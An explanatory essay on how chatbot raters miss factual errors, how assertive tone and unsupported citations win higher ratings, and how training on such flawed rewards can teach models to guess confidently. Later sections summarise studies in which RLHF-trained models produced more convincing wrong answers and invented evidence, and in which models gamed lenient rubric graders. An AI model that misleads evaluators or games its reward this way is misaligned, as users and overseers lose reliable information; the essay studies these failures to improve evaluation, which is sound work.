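These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this calculation unless a source is named. They are also for the best case, in which she spends all her checking time on A. If she checks one claim in A and one in B, her chance falls to about 5%.

Suspicion can improve the odds considerably. Let w be how many times as likely she is to pick the false claim as any one of the true ones. For her first check, the chance of picking a true claim is 14/(w + 14). For her second, if she has already used up one true claim, it is 13/(w + 13). Her chance of catching the error is therefore

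0.8 × [1 − 14/(w + 14) × 13/(w + 13)]

| How likely she is to pick the false claim, compared with any one true claim | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 6% |
| Equally likely (a random choice) | 11% |
| Twice as likely | 19% |
| Five times as likely | 37% |
| Ten times as likely | 54% |
| Certain to pick it | 80% |

The first row applies when the false claim looks more ordinary than the true ones. A rater might use both checks on surprising claims that turn out to be correct and never look up an incorrect dose that sounds routine.

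There is some evidence on how well suspicion works, but it comes from AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewed AI-written drafts that each contained one wrong company figure. Allowed a single lookup, it checked the line with the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. That makes w about 2.7. A rater whose suspicion worked equally well would have about a 24% chance of catching the error in A.

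In the same experiment, the reviewer caught none of the errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer could eventually find them all because they were wrong figures that a lookup could settle. Nine searches would help a rater less with an omission or a claim on which sources conflict.

A check may also take longer than one minute. Si and colleagues' participants took about two and a half minutes per claim with Wikipedia passages already on the screen. Niwa and colleagues' professionals took about three minutes, although they also had to read the full answer and record their evidence. At three minutes per claim, checking all fifteen claims in A would take 45 minutes, and a rater with two minutes might not finish one.

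People can check claims much faster if they don't need to investigate them. Annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of chatbot claims, checked roughly 350 claims an hour, or about one every ten seconds. A rater working at that speed could judge 11 of A's claims in two minutes. But she would have little time to open and read a page, so she would have to recognise most errors from what she already knew.

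The 80% figure is just as uncertain. It is plausible for a film's release date but too high for many specialist claims. If a search exposed the error only half the time, her chance of catching it with two random checks would be under 7%.

A rater can also reject a claim that is true. Suppose she does this with 10% of the true claims she checks. With two random checks, she has about an 18% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one claim in A, which is higher than her 11% chance of catching the real error. She could make the same mistake with B, where every claim is true. The ratings could therefore contain more mistaken objections than correct ones.

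A quick check is better at identifying answers with several errors than at finding the only mistake in a good one. If three of A's fifteen claims were false, two random checks would have about a 30% chance of exposing at least one. As chatbots make fewer errors per answer, raters doing the same amount of checking will catch a smaller share of the answers that still contain an error.

### How often current chatbots make errors

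Current error rates depend heavily on the questions and on who grades the answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports an ongoing study of seven chatbots and AI search tools ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group is conducting it for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. In the October 2026 data, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

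Answers about how to vote were worse. The researchers found that 13.9% of them were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or vote on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. On voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

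In one example, Claude gave deadlines for registering to vote in Michigan that were later than the real ones. A rater could probably find the right dates on the state's website, but she would first have to choose the deadlines from among all the claims in the answer, and a date a few days off doesn't look suspicious.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because the researchers ran part of the study through an API, which lets software send questions directly to the model. This concern is reasonable if those safeguards help voters get correct information, because the results might then overstate the errors that ordinary users see. The nonprofit replied that an internal study had found answers from the API and Claude's website comparable. Outsiders would need to see the data from that study to judge how well it answers the objection.

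In another study, the startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. It reported in May 2026 that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. For Grok the figure was nearly 52%. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with help from experts. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. The two studies used different questions, products and graders, so the gap between 5.1% and 36% doesn't mean that chatbots improved that much between May and October.

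Both figures can be used to illustrate how little a quick check adds, though neither is an error rate for chatbot answers in general. Suppose a rater has an 11% chance of catching an answer that contains an error, as in the calculation with two random checks, and never flags a correct answer. If 5.1% of all answers contain an error, 4.6% of the answers she passes will still contain one. If 36% of all answers contain an error, about 33% of those she passes will.

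## How confident style hides errors and what the model learns from it

A rater who has time for only two checks will probably look up whichever claims sound doubtful. Fewer claims sound doubtful in a confidently written answer, so its tone can affect which errors she finds. Over many ratings, tone can also affect what kind of answer the model learns to give.

### Assertive answers and the errors raters report

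In 2023 most developers treated raters' overall scores as the best available measure of a chatbot's quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well those scores reflect particular kinds of error. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of ten faults, including factual errors, refusals, repetition and bad formatting. Another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models.

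The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresents material in the user's request. Four of the ten faults had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that there was little data on them.

The error labels also had problems. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were off topic but no more likely to contain false statements, yet raters marked them as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge each fault. If so, raters would mark fewer errors in a polished answer for the same reason.

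In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to make some answers sound authoritative and persuasive, as if the model knew the subject very well, and others cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't. Raters again labelled the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because changing the tone might also change how many errors the answers contained, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

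| Tone of the answer | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the faulty answers written in an assertive style, compared with a fifth of those in an ordinary style and more than half of those in a cautious one.

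These ratios are rough. With five sets of instructions, an even split would have given the researchers about 60 answers of each kind to check, so one more error would have moved their figure by more than a percentage point. For the raters, the drop from 4.3% to 2.2% amounts to about six answers. But inconsistencies followed the same pattern. Raters reported them in 8.5% of cautious answers, 5.0% of ordinary ones and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6%, 15.2% and 19.3%. Raters had the request in front of them and didn't need to search for anything to find these errors, so a lack of outside knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

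Time may be part of the reason. Raters earned £0.60 per pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took them less than three minutes.

Two answers about sloe gin show why the cautious answers contained fewer errors. When simply asked how to make it, one of Cohere's Command models gave a recipe that described sloes as "prune plums", a different fruit. When told to sound unsure, it replied that it knew little about sloe gin and briefly described how to make ordinary gin. The second answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to make sloe gin. A rater unfamiliar with sloes would have little reason to check the first answer's description of them.

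Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Part of this may be because a model that has a good answer can state it plainly, but the researchers could not tell how much came from that and how much from raters rewarding the tone.

They found that overall scores followed the error labels more closely when the same person had just checked the answer for errors. A guideline writer could therefore put the questions about errors before the overall score.

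### Judging usefulness without seeing the evidence

An answer can also seem useful because it makes unsupported claims. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four AI search engines with 1,450 queries each for their paper *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Raters first saw the answers without citations and scored their helpfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale. Then they checked the citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.

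| Search engine | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between usefulness and citation precision is −0.96, but it is based on only four systems, whose usefulness scores span just 0.28 of a point. The correlation between usefulness and citation recall is weaker, at −0.53. Averages for whole systems also can't show whether the more useful answers within any one system had worse citations.

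Liu and colleagues have a plausible explanation that doesn't require raters to have been fooled. Bing Chat often copied sentences from the pages it cited. A copied sentence nearly always matches its source, but it may have little to do with the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat quoted two pages about biological evolution. YouChat's answer was fluent and relevant but had no citations, and it was reasonable to prefer it. The researchers see no fundamental reason why an answer can't be both useful and well supported.

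An unsupported statement can still be true, so the audit is better evidence about the rating procedure than about how often the answers were wrong. Almost nine in ten of YouChat's statements lacked full support, yet it got the highest usefulness score from raters who could not yet see any citations. A model trained only on such scores would not be rewarded for finding good evidence for its claims.

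A small study with GPT-4o suggests that better models still make convincing errors. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025) offered automatic feedback to entrants in the German Physics Olympiad. The model had notes on how an expert would solve each problem, yet 13 of its 64 sets of feedback contained at least one error. Students rated the feedback's correctness 4.4 out of 5 on average, and only two mentioned an error in their comments.

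Maus and colleagues compared ratings of right and wrong feedback on the problem that most students had attempted. The 27 students who had received correct feedback rated its correctness 4.3 on average, and the nine who had received wrong feedback rated it 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but with only nine students in one group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about a point in favour of correct feedback to nearly half a point in favour of wrong feedback. The study therefore doesn't show that the students couldn't tell right feedback from wrong.

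One student did spot a mistake and gave the feedback 1 out of 5. The system had rejected a correct solution because the student had drawn the axes in an unusual way. The student had already worked through the problem and could compare the feedback with a solution. A preference rater usually starts without a solution or much knowledge of the subject.

### What raters' written reasons can show

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference data seem to be evidence against this. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what raters discussed in 6,618 written justifications. By its classification, 61.4% mentioned correctness or completeness and 77.5% mentioned helpfulness. Only 5.9% mentioned what the researchers called stylistic factors, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive, and 0.3% mentioned how authoritative an answer sounded. The researchers attribute this to their guidance, which told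 raters to concentrate on substance.

The guidance may well have helped, but the 5.9% depends on what counts as style. The researchers classed "well written" separately, as closely related to the qualities they had asked for. It appeared in 38.0% of the justifications, and good structure in 13.5%. Good writing and structure are the qualities that could distract from the false claim in Answer A.

The sample also left out raters whose preference differed from the final result, because the researchers chose one justification for each pair of answers at random from those who agreed with it. If most raters had missed a false claim and one had caught it, the sample would not have included the objection.

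Even a complete set of justifications wouldn't show whether a confident tone had reassured a rater. She would write that the answer is accurate and informative, because she believes it is. Discussing an earlier study that asked raters for their reasons, Hosking and colleagues similarly doubt that introspection can fully reveal a rater's biases. The 61.4% therefore shows that raters had correctness in mind, but not that they judged it correctly.

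Nvidia's reward models offer a rough test of how much raters' written reasons explain their choices. If the reasons contained most of what determined a choice, a model trained to write them before giving its verdict should predict preferences better than one trained on the verdicts alone. It scored slightly worse on RewardBench, 88.1 against 90.0. This is weak evidence, because learning to write a paragraph is harder than learning to pick a winner, and the extra difficulty could have outweighed any benefit from the reasons. A direct test would have raters judge the same claims in two tones. The experiment with assertive and cautious answers came close, but its models wrote new answers for each tone, so the claims changed too.

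A rater can also follow guidelines about substance exactly and still reward style. Nvidia's 2024 guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A rater who misses a false claim in answer A will think it is as correct as answer B, and will then follow the guidelines by choosing between them on formatting and clarity. The resulting preference can be strong. Under the guidelines, if both answers are correct but one is clearer or better formatted, raters should mark that one "better", or "much better" if the difference in readability is major.

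The same guidelines told raters to search the internet "when they are unsure about correctness". A confident answer makes a rater less likely to feel unsure, and so less likely to search. If the guidelines instead listed the kinds of claims that always need a source, raters would check those claims however confident the answer sounded.

### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Raters make many mistakes that have nothing to do with style, such as misreading a question or clicking the wrong button. These mistakes do little damage as long as they are equally likely to favor either response.

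Suppose that, without mistakes, a share p of raters would prefer B to A, and that a share ε of all preferences is then flipped at random. The share of recorded preferences for B is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

As long as ε is less than one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so mistakes shrink the majority but don't reverse it. The table gives B's lead in reward when 90% of raters would prefer B and a reward model fits the recorded preferences exactly under the Bradley-Terry formula.

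| Share of preferences flipped | Recorded preferences for B | B's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A developer can make up for a smaller majority by collecting more ratings. That fits with Nvidia's finding that adding discarded outliers back to the training data lowered its reward model's RewardBench score by only 1.4 points.

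Missing A's false claim is a different kind of mistake, because it nearly always helps A. Suppose every rater who catches the claim prefers B, while 80% of those who miss it prefer A for its better structure. If a share d of raters catch it, the share who prefer B is

d + 0.2(1 − d)

A majority of raters would prefer B only if d, the chance of detection, is more than 37.5%. Two random checks gave an 11% chance, at which only about 29% of raters would prefer B. The reward model would then learn to score A about 0.9 higher than B, and its loss function could not correct this because it receives only the preferences.

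Hiring more raters makes this problem worse. Suppose five people rate each pair independently and the majority decides. If they all prefer B but each picks A by mistake 20% of the time, the majority picks A in only about 6% of cases. If each rater instead has a 71% chance of preferring A because of the missed claim, the majority picks A in about 85% of cases. The raters would also agree with one another fairly often, which might make the data look reliable.

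The reward model has to apply what it learns to answers that no rater has seen. The false claim in A may never come up again, but a confident tone will appear in thousands of answers. In the experiment with different tones, assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but raters reported errors in them less than a third as often. A reward model trained on those reports would probably treat assertiveness as a sign of accuracy. This general pattern can affect the chatbot even if no individual rating does so directly, as Google says of its own ratings.

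Some early evidence suggests that this happens. Hosking and colleagues compared how assertive various models sounded at the same level of perceived quality. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the others. Command 52B was the least assertive, although Cohere had also trained it on preference scores, using a different method. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers treat the comparison as preliminary, but it does suggest that a chatbot can earn good scores without sounding sure of everything.

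### When guessing earns a higher score

A model is most prone to overconfidence when it lacks the answer. Its reply can be a guess or an admission of uncertainty, and raters' scores determine which becomes more common. Suppose a correct answer scores 5 and an admission of uncertainty scores 3. An error scores 1 if the rater catches it, but 5 if she misses it, because she thinks the answer is correct.

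Consider questions on which the model's guesses are right 30% of the time. If raters catch a share d of the wrong guesses, the average score for guessing is

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × [d × 1 + (1 − d) × 5] = 5 − 2.8d

Guessing scores an average of 5 − 2.8d points, where d is the share of errors that raters catch. This beats the 3 points for admitting uncertainty whenever d is below 2/2.8, or about 71%. If raters catch only 11% of the errors, guessing averages 4.7 points.

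The same calculation for other levels of knowledge gives these thresholds:

| Chance that a guess is right | Guessing earns more if raters catch fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% of errors |
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% |

The first row is the most worrying because even a model that was always wrong would score higher by guessing if raters caught fewer than half of its errors. A model that was right more than half the time would score higher by guessing even if raters caught every error.

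The model doesn't need to calculate any of this, because training favours whichever kind of reply scores higher. Real ratings will also be messier than these. If raters wrongly rejected 18% of correct answers, for example, the threshold for a model that is right 30% of the time would fall from 71% to about 64%.

A guideline writer can change the thresholds by changing the scores. For the model that is right 30% of the time, raising the score for an admission from 3 to 4 means that guessing scores higher on average only if raters catch fewer than 36% of its errors. But this also rewards admissions where an answer would be more useful. If raters caught every error, the model would score higher on average by admitting uncertainty on any question that it had less than a 75% chance of getting right. InstructGPT's reluctance to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin is an example of such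 excessive caution.

Leniency towards caught errors, by contrast, encourages guessing. If a caught error earns 2 instead of 1, as it might under a cap on the overall score, guessing raises the expected rating unless raters catch at least 95% of errors. If it earns 3 or more, guessing always raises the expected rating. Under Nvidia's anchors, a rater could give an answer a 4 for overall helpfulness even after finding a false claim in it.

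*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance, even though the grader catches every error. The paper argues that models keep making things up partly because developers optimise them for such tests. It also traces some errors to the first stage of training, where a model learns to imitate text and has no reliable way to work out arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

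They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, admitting uncertainty earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. This works when the grader has an answer key. If raters caught only 11% of errors and gave full marks to the errors they missed, the same penalty would make guessing worthwhile whenever the model was more than about 9% confident. The penalty would have to be far harsher to compensate, and it would fall on the few errors that raters noticed.

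### Training on rewards that miss errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on imperfect rewards makes a model's errors harder to catch. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers could check whether each result was correct, but they trained the model on rewards that were easier to obtain.

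For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

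They then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. These time limits were not part of the training. For items the model got wrong both before and after training, the table shows how often testers accepted a wrong output as correct. It also shows how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

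| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but testers approved their outputs more often. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the higher approval, since testers earned a bonus for correct verdicts, readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

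The trained model's arguments were harder to fault. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, but these easily spotted contradictions became less common after training. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, it backed the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and a tester replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The tester could check the quotations against the passage, but had only three minutes to search thousands of words.

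In the programming task, the trained model's code became harder to read, so human testers relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's program still passed every test the human testers wrote, while the earlier one often failed the first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Accuracy then improved, and the remaining errors misled testers far less often. This suggests that flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

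### Disputes over the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and found serious problems with the reading task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the study, but while repeating one of its experiments, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions, whatever the passage contained.

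The software had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passages. According to the ICLR Blogposts account, the original study's first author replied that the human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full passages either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

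They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passages therefore made a large difference, but the choice of model or the way it reasoned probably mattered too.

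The new experiment has limits too, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, without human testers. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and they did not measure whether people would have found those wrong answers more convincing than before. The criticisms of the programming task are also less severe. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. That could explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure to get past human testers.

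The increase in accepted errors is therefore poor evidence of how much a typical RLHF system learns to mislead people. But the faulty reading task resembles a real rating problem. Neither the model nor its judge had the facts, so the most effective way for the model to increase its reward was to sound right. A chatbot is in much the same position when it answers a question about an obscure drug for a rater with no medical training and no time to search. With the full passages, the model could find the right answer, and learning to do so increased its reward even though that reward came from general preferences.

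Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people and say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. They consider paid raters a different case and doubt that the original study shows how strongly the incentive affects them. A company can require paid raters to check facts, which it can't require of its users. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors the raters catch.

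## Checking facts separately from rating helpfulness

A rater who has three minutes to judge both helpfulness and accuracy can't spend much of that time looking things up. A company can instead make fact-checking a separate task and give it to another rater, to specialists who set the criteria in advance, or to a model.

### Separate labels for each kind of error

The simplest change is to keep the same rater and add a question about accuracy. In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) had three annotators compare two chatbots' answers to each of 1,003 queries in Russian. For each of ten error types, including factual errors, contradictions and refusals, the annotators chose "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" or "both are bad". They also chose the better answer overall, based only on personal preference.

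Under the guidelines, a single error of a given type makes an answer bad on that type. An annotator who notices the false claim in Answer A therefore has to mark B better on factuality, even if she prefers A overall, and the data include both judgments. The rule is easy to apply but crude, because it ignores the number of errors. If A contained one false claim and B ten, she would have to mark both as bad on factuality.

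The separate labels add information. Under one ranking method, a Llama 2 model ranked first overall and on factuality, but a Mistral model ranked first for not contradicting itself. At least two of the three annotators chose the same factuality label in 89.3% of cases. Three people choosing at random among four labels would do so 62.5% of the time, so the annotators agreed more often than chance would predict, but by less than the 89.3% figure alone suggests.

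Agreement also doesn't show that the annotators found the errors. The published guidelines neither tell them to search nor explain how to check a fact, and Pugachev and colleagues did not compare the labels with verified answers. Although the company pays for eleven judgments on every pair, each from three people, an annotator would find A's false claim only if she already knew it was false or decided to look it up.

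If the accuracy question is on the same form as the helpfulness rating, a rater's impression of the whole answer may affect how she judges its facts, as Hosking and colleagues suspected. A company could give the accuracy question to a second rater who never scores helpfulness. This would require a second reading, and the second rater would still see how well organised the answer is, which could affect her judgement of its facts.

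### Checking an answer claim by claim

Splitting an answer into claims removes most of its polish. A person or a model lists the claims, a checker looks for evidence on each one, and a rule combines the verdicts. The false claim in A then becomes one of fifteen short statements, and the checker looks it up even if it doesn't seem suspicious.

However, the list of claims can itself be wrong. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four methods that use a language model to extract claims, including their own, Claimify, on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. For each method, the table shows how many claims it produced, how many of those followed from the answer, how much of the answer's checkable information they covered, and how many kept all the context that mattered to the fact-check.

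| Method | Claims | Followed from the answer | Checkable information covered | Kept the necessary context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |

VeriScore rarely misrepresented an answer, but it left out 44% of the information a checker could have verified. DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer, so a checker could mark A down for a claim it did not contain. These results come mostly from GPT-4o's judgments, though Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed samples by hand and usually agreed with them.

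Every method lost important context in about a fifth of the claims. In one of the paper's examples, John Smith defends government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, but the extracted claim says only that he "supports government regulations". A checker who finds him opposing regulations in healthcare might call this false. Lost context can also hide a real error. Suppose A gives the usual starting dose of lisinopril to someone who already takes a diuretic and should start on less. If the extracted claim leaves out the diuretic, the dose matches every reference and passes.

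Some sentences have more than one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify drops a sentence if the context doesn't make the meaning clear, which happened with 3.2% of sentences when it ran on GPT-4o. This avoids a verdict on the wrong reading, but any clear claims in the sentence also go unchecked. A company could send these sentences to a person.

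Claim-by-claim checking would still find A's error far more often than a quick check. Suppose the extraction method picks up the false claim as often as other checkable information, and a search exposes it 80% of the time. The chance of finding the error is then about 70% with Claimify (0.876 × 0.8) and 45% with VeriScore, compared with 11% for two random checks. Checking all fifteen claims would take 45 minutes and cost $10.50 at $14 an hour.

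It also produces many more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, and B also makes fifteen claims, all of them true, the chance that the checker rejects at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. Under REPA's rule that one error makes an answer bad, most answers with no errors would fail. So a second person has to confirm each rejection before it counts.

The most serious confirmed error is more useful to a developer than the share of claims that are true, because the share makes a serious error look trivial. Answer A gets 14 out of 15, or 93%, whether its false claim is a film date or a dose. The share also depends on how finely the method splits the text. If it divided each true claim into four and left the false one whole, A would get 98% for the same answer. Neither measure would reveal a missing warning, because the list of claims contains only what the answer includes.

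### Making the model show its evidence

Raters can check an answer faster when it comes with its evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web with a text-based browser and save passages as references before answering. Contractors for OpenAI then compared pairs of answers with their references. They could judge whether the passages supported the claims instead of researching each question themselves, a task Nakano and colleagues considered difficult and subjective.

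The contractors preferred the best WebGPT model's answers 56% of the time when comparing them with answers that people had written using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The researchers thought that WebGPT also made up fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because contractors found subtle inventions hard to spot.

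In DeepMind's GopherCite, software confirmed that each quotation matched its source word for word, and raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). The system could also decline to answer when its confidence was low. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from the same year, also showed raters evidence from web searches beside some of its answers. Many chatbots now cite web pages, so a guideline writer can require quoted evidence without building a special system.

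If reading a passage takes half a minute, a rater can check all fifteen of A's claims in under eight minutes. She would find the false one if the passage gives a different dose or none, but not if it contains the same mistake, because a source can support a false claim.

When WebGPT was asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". It was quoting an unreliable source, so a rater who checked only whether the source supported the answer would have approved it. A quotation can also come from an old page or from a good page about a different kind of patient, and a true claim may have no citation.

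Training can widen the gap between what a source supports and what is true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if most of the evidence points the other way. They also note that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on it too much. A guideline should therefore have raters judge separately whether the passage supports the claim and whether the source is reliable on that subject. For drug doses, it could name acceptable sources, such as the official prescribing information.

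### Rubrics that experts write for one question

Specialists can also write the grading criteria before the model answers. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation, and a model grades answers against it. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following.

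A physician writing a rubric for the lisinopril question could include the correct starting dose as a criterion. A grader with no medical training would then notice that response A gives a different dose. The criterion has to state the dose itself, because "Gives the correct dose" would leave the grader to look it up in another quick check.

The rubric catches A's false claim only if the physician anticipated it. If A gets the dose right but the year of the drug's approval wrong, probably no criterion covers the year and A loses no points. Writing rubrics also takes physicians' time, which is expensive. It is worth doing for a fixed set of questions that many versions of a model will answer, but physicians can't write a rubric for everything users might ask.

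### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics were designed for tests, but developers now also train on them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. In the version with explicit weights, the reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total:

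reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfall" criteria, such as avoiding misinformation. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

The single-score version did best. In the main experiments, it beat training on scores from a judge without a rubric by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench. The researchers also trained models on some HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

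| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Models wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' when given a reference answer. A company might pay experts to write one good answer per question instead of a full list of criteria. But in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A smaller improvement of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test is harder to explain this way.

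A can also win under an explicit weighted sum, even after the grader has found its error. Suppose a rubric has five essential criteria, four important, two optional and one pitfall, for a total weight of 9.3. A fails only the essential criterion on the dose and scores 8.3 / 9.3, or 89%. B gets the dose right but leaves out two important points and scores 85%. If the pitfall is to avoid misinformation and the judge also applies it to the dose error, A falls to 80% and loses to B.

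In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is trained heavily to maximise such scores. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models then regraded its answers. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the model had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three frontier models.

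With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not grow, staying between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a claim. If a criterion requires the correct dose and a warning about pregnancy, a lenient grader might pass an answer that contains only the warning.

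Some problems remained even with better grading. On medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

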